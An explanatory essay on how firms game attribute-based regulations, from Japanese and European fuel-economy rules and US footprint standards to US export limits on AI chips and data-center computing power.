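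Adding 100 kilograms to a car costs an estimated $1,600 or so, and saving one liter per 100 kilometers costs about $1,500. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, adding 50 kilograms costs only about $400 and adding 10 kilograms about $16. Automakers therefore have a strong incentive to add weight when a threshold is only a few kilograms away.

Konishi and Managi, however, write that until 2012 the government tied its tax breaks and subsidies to the older targets, not the 2015 ones. If that is correct, Ito and Sallee drew the staircase in the wrong place, and their cost estimates are doubtful. Many cars did stop just above their staircase, which supports their account, but the fleet standard also gave makers a reason to aim for those lines. The bunching results for 2001 to 2008 are unaffected because they predate the subsidy.

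Ito and Sallee used the cost estimates to simulate three policies, each of which cuts fuel use by an average of 0.76 liters per 100 kilometers, or about 10%:

| Policy | Average added weight | Cost of saving fuel, per car | Cost of added weight, per car | Total cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based targets, no trading | 33 kg | $1,319 | $524 | $1,843 |
| Flat target, no trading | None | $3,590 | None | $3,590 |
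| Flat target with trading | None | $731 | None | $731 |

The flat target without trading costs the most because light cars already meet it and don't improve, while heavy cars have to improve a great deal. Almost 30% of the cost of the weight-based targets comes from extra weight that nobody would have wanted without them.

The dollar amounts depend on how much of the change automakers made for the subsidy and how much for the fleet standard. When Ito and Sallee allow for the fleet standard, all three costs roughly double, to $3,975, $7,272 and $1,309. The ranking stays the same, and weight-based targets cost between 2.5 and 3 times as much as flat targets with trading. In the 2018 version, according to High, the ratio is two. Because Ito and Sallee later revised the study, "at least twice" is the safer estimate.

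The simulation also overstates the advantage of weight-based targets under the real rule. It requires every car to meet its own target, whereas real makers can average across their fleets, which already evens out some of the costs. It assumes that no model leaves the market, that tastes and profit margins stay the same, and that all cars cost the same to change. Ito and Sallee describe it as an illustration of the economics, not a full assessment of the Japanese policy.

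Japan kept the steps in its 2020 targets but replaced them with a continuous line in the 2030 standard, which the government adopted in June 2019. The new standard also sets a minimum fuel economy for the heaviest cars. According to DieselNet, the goal is a fleet average of 25.4 kilometers per liter, 32.4% better than in 2016. Makers can no longer loosen a target sharply by adding 10 kilograms. Added weight still loosens it slightly, though, and without steps there is no bunching for researchers to count.

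### Europe's limit and the emissions test

The European Union had used a sloping line from the start. It announced a limit on carbon dioxide from new cars in 2007, made it law in 2009 and applied it in full from 2015. Each maker's cars could emit an average of 130 grams per kilometer if their average weight was 1,370 kilograms, and the limit rose or fell by 4.6 grams for every 100 kilograms above or below that weight. Burning a liter of fuel releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide each time, so this was a fuel economy standard in different units. Unlike Japan's standard, it had large fines. A maker whose cars stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 per car.

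Carmakers in Europe added little weight, even though the standard gave them a reason to. *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) found that the average new car weighed 1,271 kilograms in 2007 and 1,280 in 2011, or 0.7% more, while its official emissions fell 14%. Carmakers also did not shift sales toward small cars. Almost all of them met the 2015 limit four years early, apparently by making the same kinds of cars much more efficient.

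Reynaert estimated how fast cars' emissions fell each year, holding weight, size and engine power constant. In the official ratings, this annual rate rose by more than 2 percentage points after 2007. When he based the estimate on measurements of the fuel drivers actually used, it rose by only about 0.7 points. About 30% of the extra progress therefore came from technology that worked on the road, and the rest appeared only in the test.

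The road measurements come from a Dutch fuel-card company. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers, who typed in their odometer reading each time they filled up. Real fuel use was about 12% above the official rating for cars released in the late 1990s and almost 55% above it for cars released in 2014. The gap widened for every large carmaker. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the official gains since the policy began were false.

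Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less carefully than other people. That would make the gap larger in every year but would not explain its growth. The growth remains after Reynaert and Sallee control for model, fuel type, month and distance driven, though controlling for the car's age reduces it from about 41 percentage points to 34. It is harder to say which policy caused the growth. All carmakers became subject to the EU limit at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and several countries began to tax cars by the same official ratings in the same years.

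The test was easy to game because carmakers paid the laboratories that ran it, and the rules did not expressly forbid them from modifying the test car. They removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to the test's fixed sequence of speeds. Some also installed software that changed how the engine ran during a test. Reynaert counts all of this as gaming, whether or not it was legal. Volkswagen's 2015 scandal involved software of this kind, but it concerned nitrogen oxides from diesel engines, not carbon dioxide.

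Carmakers in Japan and Europe both changed whatever was cheapest to change. In Japan, adding a few kilograms to a car could loosen its target by almost a fifth. Even averaged over the whole schedule, Japan's 2015 targets allowed about 10 more grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer for each extra 100 kilograms, more than twice the European allowance. In Europe, closing a 16-gram gap with weight alone would have taken about 350 kilograms per car, not counting the extra fuel the heavier car would burn. Using tape and tire pressure to improve test results added nothing to the cost of producing a car. Test cheating also happened in Japan, where Mitsubishi Motors inflated the ratings of nearly 20 models over about ten years, according to Konishi and Managi.

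Although car weights changed little in Europe, Reynaert's simulations suggest that the weight slope still did harm. He estimates that the actual rule cut real emissions by 5%, against a goal of 18%. A flat limit would have cut them by 11%, as he reports in a summary of the study. Under a flat limit, makers would have raised the prices of high-emission cars, lowered those of small ones, and adopted some new technology. The slope sets a stricter limit for smaller cars, which removes most of the benefit of selling them, so it pushed makers toward adopting technology and gaming the test. The simulation holds each car's weight fixed, so it does not estimate how much weight makers would have added. The results are consistent with the politics of the time, when France and Italy, whose makers sell lighter cars, wanted a flat limit and Germany lobbied for a steep slope.

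Reynaert and Sallee find that car buyers gained on balance from false fuel ratings, even though their cars burned more fuel than the label promised. A false rating misleads some people into choosing the wrong car, and without regulation it would also let makers charge more. Under a strict limit, though, gaming spares makers the cost of complying honestly, and they pass part of the saving on in lower prices. In their simulations, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from bad choices.

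That result leaves out climate damage. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emissions cuts at $1.2 billion a year for Europe from 2010 to 2014, with carbon at $40 a ton. Stricter testing would have cost buyers and carmakers more, but in Reynaert's simulations it would have made the policy worthwhile for society as a whole. A strict limit also makes cheating more attractive. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a strict limit roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test while all its rivals were honest.

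## Footprint-based fuel standards in the United States

American fuel economy targets depend on a vehicle's footprint instead of its weight. Footprint is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles, multiplied by the track width, the distance between the left and right tires. The 2012 curve for cars fell from about 36 miles per gallon for the smallest cars to 28 for the largest. It was flat at both ends, so a maker could not lower its target by stretching a car that was already at the large end. Regulators planned to raise the whole curve over time. By 2025 the smallest cars would have needed nearly 62 miles per gallon, according to the policy paper *Four proposals to improve the design of fuel economy standards*.

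A maker's requirement is the average of its vehicles' targets, weighted by sales. The average uses gallons per mile, because gallons are what the fleet burns:

requirement = total sales ÷ sum of (each model's sales ÷ its target)

Suppose a maker sells 100,000 small cars with a target of 36 miles per gallon and 100,000 large ones with a target of 28. Its fleet must average 31.5. If it sells 50,000 small cars and 150,000 large ones the next year, the requirement drops to 29.6, although neither target has changed. A maker whose cars all exactly meet their targets complies in both years, but its fleet burns 6% more fuel per mile in the second. Under a flat standard of 31.5, the same shift in sales would put it in violation.

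Automakers do this calculation separately for cars and for light trucks, which include pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles. Light trucks have a looser curve. From 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also limited vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions, using curves designed to match NHTSA's fuel economy curves. For more than a decade, a larger footprint therefore loosened both federal requirements.

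### Why footprint and not weight

Before the footprint curves, light trucks faced a flat standard of 20 to 23 miles per gallon, compared with 27.5 for cars. NHTSA says that strict standards in the program's early years led to large cuts in vehicle size and weight, and that these cuts raised the risk of injury and death for people in the smaller vehicles.

The footprint formula in the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) program dates from 2006. Moore (2011) explains in *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* that critics of the flat standard had worried that it endangered drivers and put American carmakers at a disadvantage. In the late 2000s, Congress required regulators to base the standards on one or more vehicle attributes related to fuel economy, so NHTSA can flatten the curve but cannot return to a single number for all cars.

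The law left the choice of attribute open. Japan, Europe and China all used weight. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, describes the case for footprint in a blog post. Using lighter materials is one of the main ways to save fuel, and a weight-based rule partly cancels the gain by giving the lighter car a tougher target. Under a footprint rule, the maker keeps the whole gain. NHTSA had also concluded that cutting a vehicle's weight without changing its footprint does not raise the risk of deaths, which was a major reason it chose footprint.

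Footprint is also harder to change than weight. According to *Product design response to policy* (Whitefoot, Fowlie and Skerlos, 2011), engineers fix a vehicle's major dimensions and engine type early in development but can still tune the engine and add fuel-saving parts long afterward. A Japanese maker could add a few kilograms to a nearly finished car to reach the next weight class, but moving an axle means redoing much of the design. The same implicit subsidy should therefore do less damage when it is based on footprint than when it is based on weight.

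Weight predicts fuel use better than area does, so a weight-based target spreads the cost of complying more evenly across makers that cannot trade credits. The agencies also favored footprint because it gave makers less reason to sell smaller cars, although smaller cars are often a cheap way to save fuel.

### A forecast of larger cars

In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, an early test of the footprint formula, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) simulated the market for 473 vehicles under the standards for model year 2014. Each carmaker in the model could change its vehicles' dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, trade acceleration for fuel economy and adjust prices. The model assumes a small group of large firms, each with some power over its prices, which is closer to the real industry than the perfect competition that Ito and Sallee assume.

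The results depend on how much buyers value size and acceleration, which is hard to estimate. Whitefoot and Skerlos therefore ran 21 scenarios covering a wide range of preferences. Vehicles grew in 20 of them, according to Science & Enterprise, a news site. In the exception, buyers' preference for size was near the bottom of the plausible range and their preference for acceleration was near the top. A bigger car is usually heavier and accelerates more slowly, so in that case the lost acceleration probably outweighed the benefit of an easier fuel-economy target.

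In the other 20 scenarios, the average vehicle grew by 1 to 16 square feet, or 2% to 32%. This growth reduced the standards' fuel economy gains by 1 to 4 miles per gallon. One year's vehicles would emit 469 to 517 billion kilograms of carbon dioxide, 5% to 15% more than the 447 billion expected had sizes stayed the same. Whitefoot and Skerlos equate this increase with adding three to ten coal-fired power plants. The incentive to increase vehicle size was stronger for light trucks than for cars.

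The forecast of "2% to 32%" is a wide range, and Skerlos told Moore that the answer was probably somewhere in the middle. The simulation is better evidence that vehicles would grow than of how much they would grow, because they grew under nearly every assumption about buyers' tastes. It also lets automakers redesign their vehicles freely, whereas real automakers redesign a model only every few years.

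The earlier study by Whitefoot and colleagues held vehicle dimensions fixed and examined how makers could respond in the meantime. Makers that complied with the standard improved their average by 3.5 miles per gallon. Design changes, mostly ones that reduced acceleration, produced 88% of the gain, and pricing produced the rest. But makers also had a reason to price light trucks to sell more of them, because trucks had lower targets. This could lower the average even though vehicle sizes stayed the same. European makers also weakened the standard's effect in the simulation, since they typically paid the low fines instead of complying and gained market share.

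### What happened to the fleet

Between 2011 and 2022, the average footprint of new American vehicles grew by about 4%, according to a 2023 analysis by Resources for the Future. Over the same years, cars fell from about 65% of sales to 40%. In other sales figures, light trucks already made up half the market in 2010. The figures probably differ because the fuel rules class some two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars.

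Growth of 4% by 2022 is near the bottom of the Michigan forecast for 2014. Even the 4% overstates how much individual models grew. Light trucks tend to have larger footprints than cars, so the average rises when buyers switch from a sedan to a pickup, even if neither model changes. The forecast may have been too high because redesign is slow and expensive, or because buyers cared less about size than most of the scenarios assumed. The figures cannot show what would have happened without the footprint curve. Under an equally strict flat standard, cars might have shrunk, as they did in the program's early years, and the rule's effect would then be larger than 4%.

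The shift from cars to trucks raised fuel use more than the growth in footprint alone did. EPA estimates that together they raised average emissions rates by about 10%. That is in the middle of the Michigan range for emissions, but the Michigan range was based on vehicles getting larger, and most of the actual increase seems to have come from the shift to trucks.

Resources for the Future compared the regulatory reward with what buyers will pay. It used the value of compliance credits in 2022 and assumed that the change left the vehicle's fuel economy and performance untouched:

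| Change to a vehicle | Extra credits for the maker | What buyers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint raised from 45 to 55 square feet | About $2,700 | About $12,000 |
| Car converted to a light truck | About $3,100 | About $8,900, for all-wheel drive alone |

The first row is the difference between a Toyota Prius v and a Mercedes S-Class, which works out to a large implicit subsidy of $270 per square foot. The credits are overstated to the extent that a bigger vehicle burns more fuel, and the institute does not estimate how much of the market's change each incentive caused.

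Buyers' taste for size is worth three to four times as much as the credits, but this doesn't mean that taste caused three quarters or more of the change. Buyers were already willing to pay for size before 2012, and makers had already enlarged their vehicles to the point where more size cost as much as buyers would pay for it. A further reward of $270 per square foot moves that point, even if it is small beside the total value of a large car. Growth over time has to be explained by what changed. The credits were new, and tastes and the cost of building large vehicles may also have changed.

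American gasoline prices fell by more than a third between 2014 and 2016, which made large vehicles cheaper to run and increased demand for them. Cheap gasoline also raises the shadow price of a fuel economy standard, so the fall in prices increased the regulatory reward for size as well. A before-and-after comparison of fleet averages cannot separate the two effects.

The footprint slope probably pushed automakers toward larger vehicles. The size of the effect is unknown, but it was probably modest because average footprint rose only 4%. The case against the car/truck boundary is stronger.

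### Turning cars into trucks

A light truck has an easier target than a car with the same footprint, so a maker can loosen a vehicle's target by getting it classified as a light truck, without increasing its footprint. Under the 2022 rules, a car could qualify if it had all-wheel drive and met a few other conditions.

The boundary between cars and trucks is a notch, like the edge of a Japanese weight class, but the reward for crossing it is bigger. The $3,100 credit for reclassifying a car as a truck exceeds the credit for adding 10 square feet of footprint. The reward also works against the purpose of the rule, because all-wheel drive adds weight and friction and so raises fuel use. Suppose a crossover gets 30 miles per gallon with two-wheel drive, against a car target of 34. Fitting all-wheel drive cuts it to 28, but if the truck target is 27, the vehicle goes from a shortfall of 4 miles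 per gallon to a surplus of 1, even though it uses more fuel.

Well before US fuel standards were based on footprint, cars had to meet a stricter standard than light trucks. Station wagons are roomy and heavy, but they counted as cars. Minivans and crossovers do much the same job but counted as light trucks. According to NHTSA, the separate standards led automakers to almost stop building station wagons and build minivans and crossovers instead.

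NHTSA gives this account in a proposal to loosen the standards, so it has a reason to make them look harmful, and some families surely preferred a minivan anyway. But the account fits the incentives, because a gap of 5 to 7 miles per gallon lasted two decades and the two kinds of vehicle were close substitutes. It is also awkward for defenders of footprint standards, because the curves that replaced the flat standards in 2011 and 2012 kept the gap.

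A shift in sales from cars to trucks is gaming when the maker fits all-wheel drive or prices its trucks lower to get the easier target. A family that switches from a sedan to a pickup because it wants a pickup also changes the fleet's average requirement, but the maker has not gamed the standard. Whitefoot and colleagues' simulations show that makers have this pricing incentive, but not how often real makers acted on it.

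### Safety

Regulators adopted footprint largely for safety, but the safety evidence is mixed. Buyers consider how well a heavier vehicle protects its own occupants and mostly ignore the danger to people in other vehicles, so they choose heavier vehicles than would be best for everyone. Research cited in the Resources for the Future post suggests that the best average weight is well below the current one.

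A footprint rule reduces one safety risk because makers no longer gain by shrinking their cars. NHTSA says this worked "to some positive effect". But the rule may increase another risk if it makes the largest vehicles grow fastest. Whitefoot and Skerlos warn of this because, in their simulations, makers gained more from enlarging light trucks than from enlarging cars. Differences in size and weight between vehicles affect crash deaths more than average size and weight do, so a fleet of small cars and much larger trucks could be deadlier than one in which every vehicle grew a little.

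Resources for the Future concluded that nobody yet knew whether the standards would make this problem better or worse. The effect depends on the full distribution of vehicle sizes and weights and on who drives which vehicles, since a large vehicle does more harm when its driver is reckless. When the agencies wrote the rules, they assumed that neither vehicle sizes nor the sales mix would change. The mix changed a great deal, so their original safety estimates were for a different fleet from the one manufacturers built.

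The U.S. Department of Transportation's September 2026 press release, *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, credits looser fuel standards with saving 1,900 lives and preventing more than 300,000 serious injuries. The estimated savings come from encouraging people to replace old cars with new ones, which are generally safer. The estimate depends on how many more cars people buy when prices fall, and it does not measure whether footprint curves make vehicles safer.

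### Repairs, and the end of enforcement

Whitefoot and Skerlos proposed making it harder for a maker to lower its target by building larger vehicles, which in practice means flattening the curve. Even halving the slope would remove most of the waste from extra size. In 2023, Resources for the Future pointed out that EPA could also narrow the gap in credits between cars and trucks, which would weaken the incentive to reclassify cars as trucks.

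In 2024, EPA flattened its curves in greenhouse gas standards due to apply from model year 2027. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published that February, repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding they rested on. This ended the best-targeted fix to the American curve before anyone could measure whether it worked.

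NHTSA's fuel economy standards remained, but Congress had already cut the civil penalty for missing them to zero in July 2025, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). With no penalty, the shadow price of the standard is close to zero, and so is the implicit subsidy, however steep the curve. The change therefore removed the main incentive to game the standard along with the main incentive to meet it. Makers may still want to comply to protect their reputations, or because they expect a later Congress to restore the fines while vehicles now in design are still on sale.

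NHTSA signed its final rule, the third of its Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) rules, on September 25, 2026. It covers model years 2022 to 2031, although most of its effect begins with model year 2028 because makers have already built the earlier vehicles. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA resets fuel economy rules while preparing future fuel targets* (2026) gives November 30, 2026 as its starting date. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, set the proposal of December 2025 beside the standards of the two previous administrations:

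| Who set the standards | Estimated fleet average, model year 2026 | Estimated fleet average, model year 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | 40.4 mpg | Not covered |
| Biden administration | 49.1 mpg | 50.4 mpg |
| Second Trump administration, as proposed | 30.4 mpg | 34.5 mpg |

The final rule raised the 2031 figure slightly, to 34.9. New vehicles averaged about 30.1 in 2024.

Two changes in the proposal account for most of the drop. NHTSA lowered the starting point, the model year 2022 standard, and slowed the annual increases to 0.5% up to 2026 and 0.25% from 2027 to 2031. It also recalculated the coefficients that define the footprint curves. Increases of 0.25% a year would add only about 0.4 miles per gallon between 2026 and 2031, but the proposed average rises by 4.1. Much of the difference probably comes from redefining light trucks, which moves vehicles onto the stricter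 curve for cars, and from a separate change that NHTSA set for 2027.

The new definition of cars and light trucks is the part of the rule that deals most directly with gaming. In *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule*, Cuccio (2026) describes the car/truck distinction as the loophole most makers had relied on, and reports that some vehicles now classed as light trucks will become cars. NHTSA's proposal, which applied the change from model year 2028, revised the tests for off-road ability and for vehicles with three rows of seats. It also introduced a "light-duty work factor". In the rules for heavier pickups, a work factor combines the load a vehicle can carry with the load it can tow, so the new factor would tie the easier truck target to carrying and towing capacity.

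This is a better proxy than all-wheel drive, but the notch remains. As long as trucks have a looser curve, an automaker gains by designing a vehicle that just passes the new tests, perhaps with a stronger hitch and stiffer springs that its owner never needs. Closing the gap between the curves would remove the reward. NHTSA can narrow the gap, but federal law requires separate standards for cars and trucks.

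NHTSA also proposed to end credit trading between makers from model year 2028. It argues that trading gave a windfall to companies that make only electric cars, paid for by other makers with money they could have spent on improving their own vehicles. This argument is partly wrong, because a maker buys credits only when they cost less than improving its own cars. The final rule amends the regulations on both credits and classification, and NHTSA refers to changes in "other compliance pathways". Ito and Sallee's case for a flat standard relies on trading, so ending it would again justify some footprint slope.

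Most of the "regulatory distortions" the agency complains about do not involve footprint. In its proposal, it criticizes the loss of station wagons, but also the extra credit that EPA gave for technologies whose savings the laboratory test could not measure, such as systems that switch off the engine when a car stops. Automakers fitted these technologies widely, and NHTSA says that their real-world benefits were uncertain and that many buyers disliked them. The agency also objects to the very high ratings the rules assigned to electric cars, which raised the fleet average that regulators then used as the starting point for gasoline cars. In June 2025, NHTSA (2025) had already interpreted the law as forbidding it to consider electric cars or credit trading when setting standards.

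Each of these complaints concerns a number that improved more than fuel use did, so they describe gaming in the sense used here, or close to it. Loosening the standard reduces these problems because it reduces λ, but it also gives up fuel savings. The Transportation Department expects the new rule to cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, cites a figure from NHTSA's own analysis that drivers will spend an average of $1,600 more on gasoline. A flatter curve and a narrower gap between cars and trucks would have reduced the distortion while keeping the standard as strict as before. If Congress restores the fines, automakers will again be able to profit from whatever slope and gap remain in NHTSA's curves.

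## Limits per chip and per data center

Regulators who write fuel economy rules never have to define what one car is. Regulators of computing power do have to define their unit, because a buyer can wire many chips together and use them as one machine. Since 2022, the US government has tried several units:

| Rule | Unit | Limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chip or circuit board | TPP of 4,800, if links to other chips are also fast | Replaced in October 2023 |
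| October 2023 | Chip or circuit board | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with high speed per square millimeter | In force |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Country, company and buyer | Allocations of total TPP | Never enforced, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| January 2026 | Chip, and each product's exports to China | TPP below 21,000, a memory speed limit, and exports of at most half of US shipments | Apparently in force |
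| November 2026 | Data center or group of linked data centers | 12 million TPP for certain customers | In force since November 19 |

### Scoring one chip

The 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security defines the score as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets. The speed is the theoretical peak with every processor on the chip running at once. If the two multiplied numbers differ in length, the bit length is that of the longer one.

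Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that many AI companies have used to train large models, performs 494.75 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. It scores only about 2,200 on 64-bit numbers, but the highest score counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data. CSET notes that TPP assumes data without zeros to skip, so those speeds don't count.

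Multiplying by bit length is a normalization too. It counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but for much AI work a 4-bit operation is worth more than that, because developers have learned to run models on 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers with little loss of quality. A developer who halves the length of the numbers gets about twice as much useful work from a chip with the same TPP, and the limit doesn't tighten in response. The rule therefore rewards research into shorter formats and chips that support them. A designer can also build a single chip that reaches the TPP limit at every bit length.

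Without the weighting, a chip could exceed a limit on operations per second by offering a short number format that its buyers rarely used, so makers would remove that format to comply.

### Two limits joined by "and"

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which computed just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 for China, which kept the full TPP of 15,832 but reduced the link speed from 900 to 400.

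A chip needed a license only if it crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by dropping below either one, and it chose the cheaper option. The limit on computing speed no longer constrained the H800, and Nvidia could have doubled the chip's computing speed without needing a license.

Slower links hold back training, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which competed with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. This supports the bureau's 2023 judgment that the redesigned chips were nearly as good for training. Once the 2023 rule dropped the link test, the A800 and the H800 both needed a license.

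### What counts as one chip

A stricter limit on each chip still leaves buyers free to use more chips. Data center chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt from these controls whatever their size. Ten of them, each with a TPP of 1,599, have slightly more peak speed than one H100. But they cost more to use, because each needs its own package, memory and power supply, and more of the data has to travel between chips. A per-chip limit therefore works like a tax on computing power, at a rate equal to the extra cost of splitting the work among chips.

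A designer could avoid most of this overhead by mounting the ten chips on one circuit board, where the wiring between them is short and fast. The rule prevents designers from using this to get around the limit by adding up the TPP of everything on the board. CSET explains that dies in one package have counted together since October 2022, as have packages on one board. The legal definition of an integrated circuit is broad enough to include a whole board, so four chips on a board with a TPP of 1,500 each would count as a single device with a TPP of 6,000.

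The rule adds chips together only when they are on the same board. Chips on separate boards have to communicate through connectors and cables, which are usually slower and cost more, so the rule draws its line about where splitting up the chips starts to reduce speed and raise costs. Better links between boards reduce these disadvantages even if the limits stay the same.

*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than a million accelerators that companies designed for China to fall just within these limits and shipped legally. They included Nvidia's H20, whose speed per square millimeter is low enough to escape the 2023 limit. If each had a TPP of about 2,400, a million of them would together have the peak speed of roughly 150,000 H100s.

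### From chips to data centers

Chinese companies could also use the best chips without buying any. The 2023 rule required a license to sell controlled chips to a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary, but the same company could rent time on identical chips from a foreign cloud provider. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion. The bureau concluded in that opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not an export.

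The gap became large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote in May that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of the computing power from these investments in contracts of five to seven years, which was legal at the time.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit total computing power instead. It set allocations of total processing performance (TPP) for countries and for some companies. Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small amounts, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That is about 1,700 H100s. Because the allowance applied to each buyer, two affiliated companies that the bureau accepted as separate buyers could together have imported twice as much as one.

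The country totals had a similar weakness. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a company's chips stopped counting against the host country's allocation once the company received its own authorization. A country could therefore make room for more chips by getting its largest buyers authorized. Nobody knows whether firms would have exploited these weaknesses, because the government never enforced the rule.

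The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 counts computing power by data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The rule requires a license for a "significant volume" of computing power, defined as more than 12 million TPP. The requirement applies to data centers anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the computing power will go to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

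Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data center can provide at most 757 H100s to these customers without a license. The limit applies to speed, not to the total amount of computation, so a customer can make up for a small cluster by using it for longer. Running nonstop at their 16-bit peak, 757 H100s would perform about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a year.

### What "linked" invites

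If the limit applied only to single data centers, a cloud company could avoid it by building ten small ones, so the rule also counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A company that provides 750 H100s to Chinese customers at each of ten sites is under the limit if the sites aren't linked, but at almost ten times the limit if they are.

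An operator can therefore comply by cutting the connections between sites, and the cost of doing so depends on what customers use the chips for. Answering users' questions with a finished model splits easily, because each request needs only a few chips and the sites have no need to communicate. Training one large model across sites is much harder without fast connections. The limit should therefore restrict training more than everyday use. That fits the government's purpose, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes from the rule: to undermine Chinese companies' ability "to train advanced SI models". (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.)

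Some training methods let groups of chips work separately for long stretches and exchange results only occasionally. A Chinese lab could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated cloud companies and connect them with its own software, and each company would see only its own small share. It is unclear whether those sites count as linked, and the license requirement depends on what the supplier knows.

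This limit is harder to design around than the circuit board rule, but also harder to enforce. An inspector can see which chips share a board, but to tell whether two data centers operate as a unified whole, the inspector would need to know how their operators route work and store data.

Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the government might count them together. It also suggests that they consider separating the computing power they provide to affected customers from the rest. Separation gives an operator a clear count to show the government, but doesn't by itself reduce the computing power available to Chinese customers.

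*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule also exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping or social media site shows its users. As with the boundary between cars and light trucks, a company gains by getting its work classified in the category with looser rules. Many of the same chips could train a language model. To limit this, the rule requires a license if a data center switches from exempt to restricted work, though officials would have to learn of the switch to enforce this.

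The early response was a broad retreat from Chinese business. About $12.58 billion of AI cloud business had been delayed or canceled by early December, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a news summary of a report by the firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia also reportedly told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The report itself, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), describes suppliers and investors pulling back from anything related to China.

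Only part of this can be a response to the 12 million limit. The same rule introduced license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Congress was investigating chip smuggling at the time. Data centers that already served the affected customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, so it is too early to look for bunching at 757 H100s. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train their models at home and run them abroad, a split that the word "linked" encourages.

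### A cap measured against American sales

In January 2026, the US government loosened its policy on direct sales of advanced chips to China. Until then, it had presumed it would deny license applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, which often limits how fast it runs a language model. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.

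The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,900, which is less than 1% below the limit. Officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing products, much as Japan's regulators based their targets on cars already on sale.

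A chip has to be under both limits, so a maker can't get around one limit by lowering the chip's score on the other measure, as Nvidia did in 2022. The summary of the rule also restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which would stop makers from designing new chips to fit just under the limits. But the list of conditions that exporters must certify doesn't repeat this restriction. It requires them to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch.

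The definition of memory bandwidth excludes memory that a chip reaches over its links to other devices, as long as the maker counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule does not limit it. A designer could therefore attach extra memory through those links without raising the chip's regulated memory bandwidth.

The policy also caps the total TPP of a product that a company can export to China and Macau at 50% of the TPP it has shipped of that product for use in the United States since launch. If a company has shipped a million H200s for use in the United States, it can export up to 500,000.

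This rule caps the ratio of H200 sales in China to H200 sales in the United States at one half. As with any ratio cap, the firm receives an implicit subsidy of λr for each unit it adds to the denominator, and here r is one half. Suppose that one more H200 sold in China would earn Nvidia $8,000. If the cap is binding, each additional H200 sold in the United States is worth $4,000 to Nvidia beyond the profit on that sale, because it allows half a chip more to go to China. Nvidia could therefore profit from discounting the H200 in the United States.

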